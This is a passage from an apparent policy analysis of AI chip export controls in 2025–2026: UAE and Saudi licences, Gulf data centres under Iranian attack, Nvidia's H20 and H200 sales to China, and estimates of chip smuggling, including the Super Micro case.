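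An approved company may buy any number of chips, so Just Security is legally correct that G42 can now buy millions, but only until April. After that, G42 and Core42 must either be "U.S. companies" or apply to stay on the list. The law firm Morgan Lewis pointed out in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) that the rule does not define that phrase. According to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42.

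### What the buyers gave besides money

The UAE's purchases depended partly on its investing in the United States. The White House said in May 2025 that the UAE had committed to build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those it built at home. The Commerce Department reportedly pressed the UAE to keep its investment promises before authorising the November sales. In 2026 MGX, BlackRock and their partners bought Aligned, an American data centre company, at a valuation of $40 billion including debt. They then committed another $5 billion to it, according to Rahman (2026), in *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn for Aligned Data Centres after closing acquisition*.

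The UAE also accepted that American companies would use most of the chips in the country. Under the terms Reuters reported, those companies would get four chips for every one that went to G42. A count of chips by country would credit all five to the UAE, although G42 would control only one.

G42 had to distance itself from China as well. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both the United States and China. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, under an agreement that the U.S. and UAE governments backed. But Just Security reports that the State Department hinted at continuing concerns in 2025, and that members of Congress repeated intelligence warnings about the UAE's relations with China.

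The November licences came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the Commerce Department has not published. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, supported the sales but argued in a January 2026 memo that the requirements should be public so that companies would know what they had to build. Publishing them would also let outsiders judge how strict they are. The July rule sets no comparable conditions on chip purchases by the companies it lists.

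Military support was another reason for the upgrade. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for American security interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Officials also mentioned Emirati investment in the United States, which they valued at more than $1 trillion.

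### From 5 gigawatts to two finished buildings

Soliman puts the need at roughly 500,000 chips per gigawatt, or 2 kilowatts each, close to the figure for OpenAI's Abilene site. A 5 GW campus would then hold about 2.5 million chips. The 35,000 that G42 could buy from November 2025 come to 1.4% of that and would use about 70 MW. (Just Security's figure of 100 MW for the same chips may include cooling.)

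| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 5 GW campus, about 2.5 million chips | More than 6 GW by Humain, about 3 million chips |
| Authorised for the national company in November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s | Up to 35,000 GB300s |
| Authorised since July 2026 | No numerical limit for approved recipients | No general exemption |
| Known deliveries to the national company | A "first batch" of unstated size before July 2026 | At least some Blackwell chips in December 2025 |
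| State of construction in late 2026 | 200 MW built at the campus and being commissioned | Contractor chosen for the 6 GW campus |

On 8 December 2026, Khazna, the G42 company building the Abu Dhabi campus, announced that it had finished the first two buildings. Together they can supply 200 MW of computing capacity, 4% of the full plan. The site was only then starting commissioning, when engineers test the power and cooling before regular use, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Khazna was also about to deliver a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, a smaller emirate, according to Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026).

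Filling the two Abu Dhabi buildings would take about 100,000 chips, almost three times what G42's 2025 licence covered. That limit could have left the campus with finished halls that G42 was not allowed to fill, but the July rule removed it. Neither G42 nor its American partners have said how many chips have arrived since.

The construction itself was quick. Khazna finished 200 MW almost 19 months after the presidents' ceremony, and Abilene had the same capacity running 19 months after builders began clearing the land. The UAE was only slightly behind one of the fastest American projects, despite the war around it.

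Saudi Arabia is further behind. MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) reported in September that Humain had chosen a contractor for its 6 GW campus, on terms that involve the builder during design. Humain and the developer DataVolt also plan 100 MW at Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea, according to TradeArabia's *HUMAIN, DataVolt to develop 100MW of NEOM AI Data Center* (2026). Money is scarcer than these plans suggest. Humain was trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a Bloomberg story in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. At Epoch AI's standard rate of $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 66 MW, or 1% of the planned 6 GW.

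Planned data centres across the Gulf were still almost entirely at the design stage in October 2026, according to MEED's *Gulf data centre ambitions face delivery test* (2026).

### The war with Iran

American and Israeli strikes on Iran in 2026 led Iran to attack the Gulf monarchies, and data centres in Bahrain and the UAE were among its first targets. Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still down in the summer. Iran's Revolutionary Guards released a video threatening the Stargate UAE site. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain again.

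Before the war, the Gulf's main attraction for builders was speed. Just Security cites a model by two of its contributors that puts the average time to connect a 100 MW data centre at about 22 months in the UAE and two years in the United States. The contributors then assumed a six-month delay, 10% higher costs for everything except the computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5% of the investment each year. On those assumptions, a UAE data centre would probably earn less than a US one.

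The delay probably does most of the damage. Insurance for a gigawatt that costs $38 billion is $190 million a year. If the building and its power supply cost $10 billion, the extra building cost is about $1 billion. At the rent estimated for Anthropic's Louisiana campus, six months without a tenant would cost a 1 GW site $3.6 billion. An owner who waits to buy the chips until the building is ready would lose less.

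In September the UAE was quietly revising its plan for the 5 GW campus because of the attacks, according to six people familiar with the matter who spoke to Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). They said the war had made officials rethink how and where to build critical infrastructure. Spreading the buildings out would make them harder to destroy at once, but each site would need its own power and protection. Khazna told Bloomberg that it had seen no drop in customers' demand or confidence, though it would have a commercial reason not to disclose one.

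The foreign partners have been more guarded. OpenAI has scaled back its plans for Stargate sites in other countries, and the Abu Dhabi campus has reportedly stopped using the Stargate name for its first phase. Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, told Bloomberg that Gulf funds can pay for buildings and electricity, but he thinks the projects could end up as expensive property with no servers unless Western cloud companies make long-term commitments and US rules become clearer.

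### Arguments over the sales

Supporters of the sales argue that the Gulf can add to the compute available to American AI companies. Soliman describes competition with China as a "compute marathon" in which the United States needs partners abroad to stay ahead, and sees the Gulf as a base for serving customers in Asia and Africa. Gulf sites add compute if American developers have chips but no power for them. If chips are scarce, each one sent to Abu Dhabi is one fewer for a data centre in Texas, and the total stays the same. Chips and power were both scarce in 2026, so the Gulf sites probably added some compute, but less than their full capacity.

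Gulf energy is also limited. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the campus at full size could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand. That implies a total current demand of around 20 GW, so the UAE would have to build a good deal of new generation. Gulf investors also don't need chips at home before they will invest in American AI. State-backed funds from the region already own shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. In November they were reportedly discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 to $30 billion, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026).

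If the United States refused to license these sales, the buyers might turn to Huawei for small projects, but Huawei makes too few chips to supply the largest ones. A campus with 2.5 million GB300s would have the computing power of about 6.25 million H100s, or 8.2 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. The highest estimate of Huawei's output in 2025 is about 800,000 chips, so supplying that campus would take about ten years of production at that rate. The UAE's threat to buy Chinese chips would become more credible if Huawei greatly expanded its output and had chips to spare after supplying Chinese customers.

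Opponents worry most about China getting the use of the chips. The UAE is a trading hub whose sea and air links make it a convenient place to divert goods. BIS acknowledges the risk and keeps an export control officer there. Smuggling out a large share of a campus's chips would be hard to hide, but a Chinese company could rent them without moving them. Just Security warns that the earlier licences limited such remote access, and that those limits lapse where no licence is needed. The November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies has partly closed this gap. Core42 is one of the two Emirati companies that benefit most from the UAE's new status. Its chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, has dismissed some of the criticism as "inaccurate" and argues that the new status will strengthen AI security, according to Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen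 AI security*.

The war has strengthened the objection about dependence. If American developers come to rely on Gulf data centres, Iran can threaten part of their compute, and the host governments gain influence over American AI policy. The risk is tolerable at 200 MW, since Abilene alone has four times that capacity, but it would be much harder to accept at 5 GW.

Critics also allege conflicts of interest. Before the November 2025 licences, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and G42's chairman, paid half a billion dollars for part of a cryptocurrency venture that Trump's family had set up with the family of his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. MGX used the venture's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC story. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the Commerce Secretary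 to testify about the July rule. The order of events doesn't prove that the deals influenced the licences, and BIS had military and commercial reasons to favour the UAE. But the suspicion is understandable, because BIS gave no reason for promising favourable treatment to MGX by name.

### Whether wealth bought access

The difference in how Washington treated Saudi Arabia and the UAE is the best evidence of what money can do. Both countries are rich, and both received the same licence on the same day in November 2025. Eight months later, only the UAE got an exemption, for which BIS mostly cited defence and the war. Wealth got both countries into the negotiation, since Washington would probably not have discussed gigawatts with a country that couldn't pay for them, but it didn't determine what each received.

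Gulf investors have bought more in places where chips don't need an export licence. MGX now owns part of a large American data centre company, and in July it raised $49 billion for AI deals, enough for about 1.3 GW of data centre capacity at Epoch AI's figure for the cost per gigawatt. Such investments bring a share of the profits from compute, but not the right to decide who uses it or to move it to Abu Dhabi.

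Negotiated access can be withdrawn. BIS can remove a company from the list if relations worsen or a new administration takes office, and this would soon affect a data centre that needs new chips every few years. G42 has the most to lose, because it has to become an American company to be sure of keeping its exemption after 6 April 2027. The UAE would then have secured the chips by giving up control of the company that buys them.

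## Nvidia's H20 and H200 and legal sales to China

China's largest technology companies can afford Nvidia's best chips but can't freely buy them. Asked in 2024 whether DeepSeek planned to raise capital, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, replied that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was bans on shipments of advanced chips. The quotation is from ChinaTalk's translation, *Deepseek*. Waves, part of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, published the original interview, Yu's *Unveiling DeepSeek* (2024), on 17 July.

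Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, funded DeepSeek and had a reserve of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Liang estimated that Chinese developers might need four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their model designs and their data were each half as efficient. If so, a shortage of chips hurt them more than it would have hurt an American company.

DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in 2026, including 20 billion from Liang himself, according to Guiji Guancha Pro (2026), a Chinese technology publication. Chinese media reported that Liang had told investors of a continuing reliance on Nvidia's chips, but a Bloomberg story in Fortune (2026) said Bloomberg had not verified the leaked transcript.

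### Chips designed to stay below the limits

Under the US rule of October 2022, a chip needed a licence for China if its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. Nvidia could therefore avoid the licence requirement by bringing a chip below just one of these limits. It cut the link speed of the A100 to 400 GB/s and sold the result in China as the A800. The H800 was an H100 with the same cut. Chinese companies could never legally buy the H100 itself, as the policy analyst Gregory Allen told a committee of the US House of Representatives.

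Slow links mainly affect training, when chips constantly pass results to each other. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and controlled both chips. The new thresholds used TPP together with performance density, which is TPP divided by the processor's area. A chip with a TPP below 2,400 needed no licence if its density was below 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, came in just under both:

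TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368

performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 mm² ≈ 2.9

This time Nvidia restricted the processor's calculating speed and left the links fast. It also gave the H20 faster memory than the H100 has.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Link speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2.0 TB/s | 600 GB/s |
| A800 | 4,992 | 2.0 TB/s | 400 GB/s |
| H100 | 15,800 | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H800 | 15,800 | 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s |
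| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s |

Memory bandwidth matters for inference because a chip has to read the model's active weights from memory to produce each token. A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. If a chip serves one user at a time, its memory limits it to

H20: 4,000 GB/s ÷ 70 GB ≈ 57 tokens per second

H100: 3,350 GB/s ÷ 70 GB ≈ 48 tokens per second

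So the H20 can be faster than the H100 at this task, despite having less than a sixth of the H100's rated speed. The advantage shrinks or disappears when a chip serves many users together, because it then reads the weights once for all of them and spends more of its time calculating. In training, where calculation is usually the limit, the H20 would take about 6.7 times as long as the H100.

### Permission to sell the H20, and few buyers

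Nvidia began selling the H20 in 2024, and it accounts for most of the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies have bought legally since then. In April 2025 the US government imposed a licence requirement on the H20 and on any other chip that matched its memory or link speed, which the 2023 thresholds had not covered. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and supply contracts it could no longer use.

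The government changed its mind in July. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its proceeds in return for licences.

By then Beijing was discouraging purchases. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia on 31 July over alleged back doors in the H20, which Nvidia denied. Chinese regulators later banned imports of the H20 and the RTX 6000D, another scaled-down Nvidia chip, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

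H20 sales were about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call. They had been $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April. At a commonly reported price of $12,000 to $15,000 each, $50 million buys about 4,000 chips. If Nvidia owed the US government 15% of all those sales, it would pay $7.5 million. Nvidia blamed the lack of large orders on geopolitics and stronger competition in China.

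In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire called China's refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". McGuire reasoned that China was short enough of compute for any American chip to help, so Beijing was probably holding out for a better one. Trump then offered a better chip, but Beijing restricted that one too.

### What happened to the H200

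On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more memory, and its TPP is 6.7 times that of the H20. This was far above the existing export thresholds, and the administration did not try to have Nvidia slow the chip down.

BIS set the conditions in January 2026. It limited total shipments to half of what Nvidia sold in the United States and required an independent US laboratory to test the chips. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, so they had to pass through the United States on their way to China, and the government charged a 25% tariff when they entered. The tariff is probably safer legally than the 15% share of H20 sales, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but not on imports.

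By May, Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, but Beijing still had to allow the imports. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should give priority to Chinese chips for inference.

ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200 deliveries in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's US licence allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. Hong Kong, the obvious place for them, lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

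About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed sources. An eight-chip server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so running all of them would take about 765 megawatts before cooling, nearly as much as OpenAI's whole Abilene site.

On 17 November Nvidia stopped selling too. Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned the week before, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress gave no reason. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*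 (2026).

News reports often mix up the number of chips that a government allowed, that customers ordered and that customers received. For the H200 these were very different:

| Stage | Number of H200s |
|---|---|
| Ordered by Chinese companies for 2026, as Reuters reported in December 2025 | More than 2 million |
| Allowed by US licences | Up to 1 million, if all ten companies had the same allowance |
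| Total that Beijing might approve, as reported in July | Fewer than 200,000 |
| Stored in Hong Kong in early November | About 600,000 |
| Sold to China in the quarter to 25 October | About 80,000 |
| Received in mainland China | About 10,000 each for several large companies |

The figure of 80,000 chips is a rough estimate based on revenue. Kress said Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China that quarter, which is 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. This fits the report of about 10,000 chips each for several companies, but it is hard to reconcile with the stockpile of 600,000 chips, which would be worth $18 billion at the same price. Nvidia may still own most of those chips or may have sold them to intermediaries outside China, or the sources may have overstated the number.

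An American licence was only one of the permissions a Chinese company needed. In the autumn of 2026, a company could have the money, a licensed supplier and a chip waiting in Hong Kong, and still be unable to install the chip because the Chinese government objected.

The shortage has raised prices. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, or about $111,000 per chip, three times as much as a year earlier. DeepSeek's $7.4 billion would buy about 67,000 chips at that price, compared with 200,000 at the old one. A chip shortage can therefore make money a constraint even for a company as well funded as DeepSeek.

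Chinese companies also looked for chips that needed less government approval. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a less powerful graphics card that complies with the export rules. At list price, the orders were worth more than $35 billion, almost 15 times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales that quarter. They might not all be filled, though, as Beijing had already blocked one such card.

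### How far H200 sales could narrow the gap

Opponents of the sales were mostly worried about volume. McGuire considered a scenario in which Nvidia exports 3 million H200s to China in 2026. Those chips would provide slightly more compute than ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute available to China, including smuggled and rented chips. McGuire calculated that China couldn't make that much compute in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split the chips equally, each would get 750,000, or about two-thirds of the compute that Colossus 2 had in June 2026.

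The Institute for Progress compared how much of the AI compute produced in 2026 each country would get. The results depend on how many bits developers use for each number, because Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers and the H200 can't.

| | US advantage, 8-bit numbers | US advantage, 4-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 21 times | 49 times |
| Unlimited H200 sales | 1.3 to 4.0 times | 2.1 to 6.7 times |

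The ranges in the bottom row reflect different assumptions about Chinese demand and how quickly suppliers can expand. IFP's summary gives the lowest figure as 1.2.

The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the sales. The scenarios with sales include some smuggled Blackwells, while the top row includes none, so smuggling accounts for part of the fall. The figures also leave out chips made before 2026, of which the United States has far more. But the conclusion that unlimited sales would greatly reduce the American advantage doesn't depend on these details.

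The Institute for Progress answered the common objection that the H200 is an old chip by comparing performance per dollar, since a buyer can make up for slower chips by ordering more of them. For training with 8-bit numbers, the H200 gives 70% as much compute per dollar as the B300, so a Chinese developer could match an American training cluster for about 50% more money. For many kinds of inference, the two chips cost about the same to use, though Blackwell chips like the B300 have up to a fivefold advantage on the work that suits them best. If developers learn to train with 4-bit numbers, an H200 cluster would fall to 20% of the B300's performance per dollar, which would make the Institute's argument much weaker.

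The Institute for Progress added that H200s compete with Blackwells for scarce memory and packaging, a problem the January rule's protection for American orders only partly addresses.

### The case for selling

Supporters argue that exports pay for American research and keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In 2025 he had estimated that the market was worth about $50 billion a year.

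Nvidia can manage without $50 billion in sales to China. It reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026, and at that rate $50 billion is about 12% of a year's data centre sales. In the same quarter it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, about three times its operating expenses of $9.2 billion, so it is unlikely to be cutting research because of lost sales in China. As long as Nvidia can sell everything its suppliers make, some of the revenue from China would only replace revenue from other customers.

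The argument about dependence is stronger. Most Chinese developers write their software for Nvidia's chips, and switching to other chips means rewriting and testing a lot of it. Liang said in the 2024 interview that many Chinese chip projects struggled because they lacked a supporting technical community. If American controls force Chinese developers to use Huawei's chips, Huawei gets the users it needs to improve its software.

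The Institute for Progress replied that Beijing would create this demand anyway by telling companies to buy Chinese chips. Beijing's behaviour in 2026 supports that reply. It allowed some H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, but tried to reserve inference for domestic suppliers. American sales can create dependence only as far as Beijing allows, and Beijing has good reason not to allow it when an American minister says openly that dependence is the goal.

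However, the H200 sales barely tested either side's predictions. About 80,000 were sold, less than 3% of the number in McGuire's scenario and too few either to transform Chinese AI or to keep China's developers dependent on Nvidia. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would matter more, because they would raise ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total compute by about a fifth, or by a third if rented chips are excluded.

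### A forecast for 2026

A forecast from the first half of 2026 put China's purchases of AI chips that year at the equivalent of about 320,000 B300s, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. Legal H200s were to make up about 60% of this, Huawei's chips 25%, and smuggled or illegally made chips the rest. Since a B300 has about 2.5 times the rated speed of an H200, the forecast implies

320,000 × 0.6 × 2.5 = 480,000 H200s

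Nvidia's sales in the quarter to October came to about a sixth of that. The whole year's total may be higher, but Nvidia expected little from China. Its August outlook for the quarter assumed no revenue from data centre chips there.

If the rest of the forecast was right, using 80,000 H200s instead of 480,000 would lower the total to the equivalent of 160,000 B300s, just inside the range. The forecast was much closer on supply, since more H200s had reached Hong Kong by November than China was forecast to buy all year. The H200 forecast was wrong mainly because Beijing didn't let most of those chips in.

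## Chip smuggling and the Super Micro case

A Chinese company that can't get chips with both governments' permission can try to buy them on the black market. Smuggling here means bringing controlled chips into China without the required US export licence, so renting chips that stay in another country doesn't count. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), selling export-controlled chips inside China isn't illegal, so many sellers advertise them. Outsiders know about the trade mostly from journalists who contacted those sellers and from prosecutors in the United States and Singapore.

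### What the prosecutors allege

The largest case concerns servers from Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds Nvidia's chips into finished machines. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the company and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor.

The indictment, as summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, alleges that the defendants directed a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The company presented itself as the end user, but prosecutors say it was a pass-through and that brokers sent most of the servers to customers in China without a licence. The defendants allegedly hid this from Super Micro's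 compliance staff with false records and staged inspections.

The pass-through company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers, a figure that news reports often give as the amount smuggled. Prosecutors give a figure for arrivals in China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth of servers went there. For the rest, they argue that the company had nowhere to store or use so many machines.

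Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, half of them Nvidia B200s, with a combined computing power of 141,000 H100e. That is slightly more than the first building at OpenAI's Abilene site. If the $510 million of servers had the same mix of chips, their combined power was about 29,000 H100e, a third of what Huawei's Horinger campus had running in August 2026.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Sentencing is due in September 2027. Liaw has left the board and pleaded not guilty, and Chang hasn't appeared in court (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Liaw's trial, originally set for November 2026, has reportedly moved to March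 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026).

On 8 December prosecutors added a fourth defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). They allege that Shao's companies ordered servers while hiding that the orders were for customers in China and for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that one of those companies develops parts for Chinese missiles and radar. Shao and Chang are fugitives.

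Super Micro is not a defendant. It has cut ties with the people charged in March, and said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. Sun's plea is strong evidence that someone diverted servers to China, but it doesn't establish how many, or whether Liaw took part.

### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI's estimate of all smuggling through 2025 starts from a list of allegations in indictments and news reports:

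| Alleged case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | About 80,000 | About 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | About 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | About 27,000 | About 30,000 |
| Total | About 157,000 | About 282,000 |

The smaller cases range from six to 10,000 chips. The two largest cases account for almost 90% of the total, so the estimate depends heavily on how much of those allegations is true.

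Some of the chips on the list may never have reached China, and some smuggling is surely missing from it. Epoch AI corrects for both with repeated random draws, as in its estimates of chip sales. A simpler calculation from the middle of each range shows how it works:

1. Between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the Super Micro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips did. Taking the midpoints and adding the smaller cases leaves about 190,000 H100e.
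2. About 80% of what the allegations say is accurate, which leaves 190,000 × 0.8 ≈ 152,000 H100e.
3. Journalists and investigators have found about 25% of all smuggling, so the total is 152,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e.

Epoch AI's median from this side of the model is 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The simple calculation gives a somewhat higher number because it multiplies midpoints, while Epoch AI takes the median of thousands of random draws.

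The detection rate matters most and has the least evidence behind it. Nobody has measured it for chips. Epoch AI was guided by estimated detection rates of about 25% for tax evasion and about 33% for corporate fraud. It expects a higher rate for chips than for some other kinds of smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often uncover that person's earlier shipments. The rate could be higher still if measured in chips rather than schemes, since the biggest schemes are probably the easiest to notice.

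The report is also inconsistent about how uncertain the rate is. Its main text gives a 90% range of 10 to 80%, while a footnote gives 10 to 60%. The median is about 25% in both. The choice affects only the low end of the estimate, as the simple calculation shows:

| Share of smuggling detected | Total from known cases | After blending with the resale estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.52 million H100e | 1.19 million H100e |
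| 25% | 610,000 H100e | 650,000 H100e |
| 60% | 250,000 H100e | 430,000 H100e |
| 80% | 190,000 H100e | 390,000 H100e |

The last column weights the known cases at 60% and holds the other estimate, described below, at 700,000. Epoch AI says it gives the known cases more weight but doesn't state the exact weights.

The December indictment suggests that some chips may have been counted twice. In April, Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and the pass-through company in the Super Micro case as separate businesses with different suppliers, but prosecutors now say that some of the diverted servers were for Megaspeed. The two may still be separate. If all of Megaspeed's missing chips were also among the Super Micro servers, however, the list would shrink from 282,000 to 171,000 H100e, and the simple calculation would give about 430,000 instead of 610,000. But new cases keep appearing. In early October,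 prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China.

### Counting sellers instead of shipments

Epoch AI made another estimate of chip smuggling from the Chinese resale market. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell controlled chips. Epoch AI therefore assumed that there were 38 to 150 sellers that year, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. It also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips go through a dealer, and increased its estimate to include those that buyers import themselves.

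With a typical value from the middle of each range, the figure for 2024 would be

75 sellers × 1,600 chips ÷ 0.82 ≈ 146,000 chips

The range for each seller is so wide because the trade includes both shops that move a few dozen chips a month and much larger dealers. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion in Nvidia chips entered China between April and July 2025, while the H20 was banned, and that one dealer accounted for almost $400 million of it. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. A few undiscovered dealers of that size would raise the total substantially, so this method's estimate has a long upper tail. Its median for 2024 and 2025 together is 700,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

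Epoch AI then averaged random draws from the two estimates and published a figure of 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The result is closer to the resale estimate, even though Epoch AI gave that estimate less weight, because the estimates are skewed. For example, if two methods each gave 400,000, 500,000 or 1.5 million with equal probability, each would have a median of 500,000, but their average would have a median of 950,000.

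Averaging also narrows the range, because a very high draw from one estimate is usually averaged with a more ordinary draw from the other. This is reasonable only if the two methods' errors are independent, and they may not be. Five cases appear in the evidence for both, and some of the chips that the Financial Times saw on sale may have come from the Super Micro scheme. If Epoch AI had instead picked one of the two estimates at random for each draw, the median would have been between 530,000 and 700,000, the low end around 200,000, and the high end between 1.6 and 2.3 million. The headline figure would barely change, but 290,000 is probably too high for the low end. Epoch AI also says the total almost certainly exceeds 300,000, which is hard to reconcile with the 5% chance its range leaves for a total below 290,000.

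### How the other estimates compare

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the first detailed estimate of chip smuggling. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS warns that these claims are patchy and probably unreliable. Several dealers could also be advertising the same chips.

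ChinaTalk took the CNAS figure for 2024 and simulated 2025 separately. Epoch AI's comparison, with 90% ranges in brackets, puts the three side by side:

| | CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
| Chips in 2025 | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |
| H100e in 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
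| H100e in 2025 | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |

Epoch AI's totals are higher partly because it assumes that smugglers handled better chips. It thinks about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s, compared with 67% in the CNAS model, and that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were newer Blackwell chips. ChinaTalk gets its total of 452,000 H100e, part of its count of all Chinese compute, by treating each of the CNAS chips as a full H100. With the CNAS mix, which includes many older A100s, the total would be about 415,000.

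The three estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS work, Epoch AI's resale model uses the CNAS method and some of its ranges, and all three rely on many of the same news stories. A single case can also change them a lot. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100e to 312,000 after the Super Micro charges became public.

### A check from customs records

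Trade statistics provide evidence independent of prosecutors and reporters. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia for 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion in server exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion.

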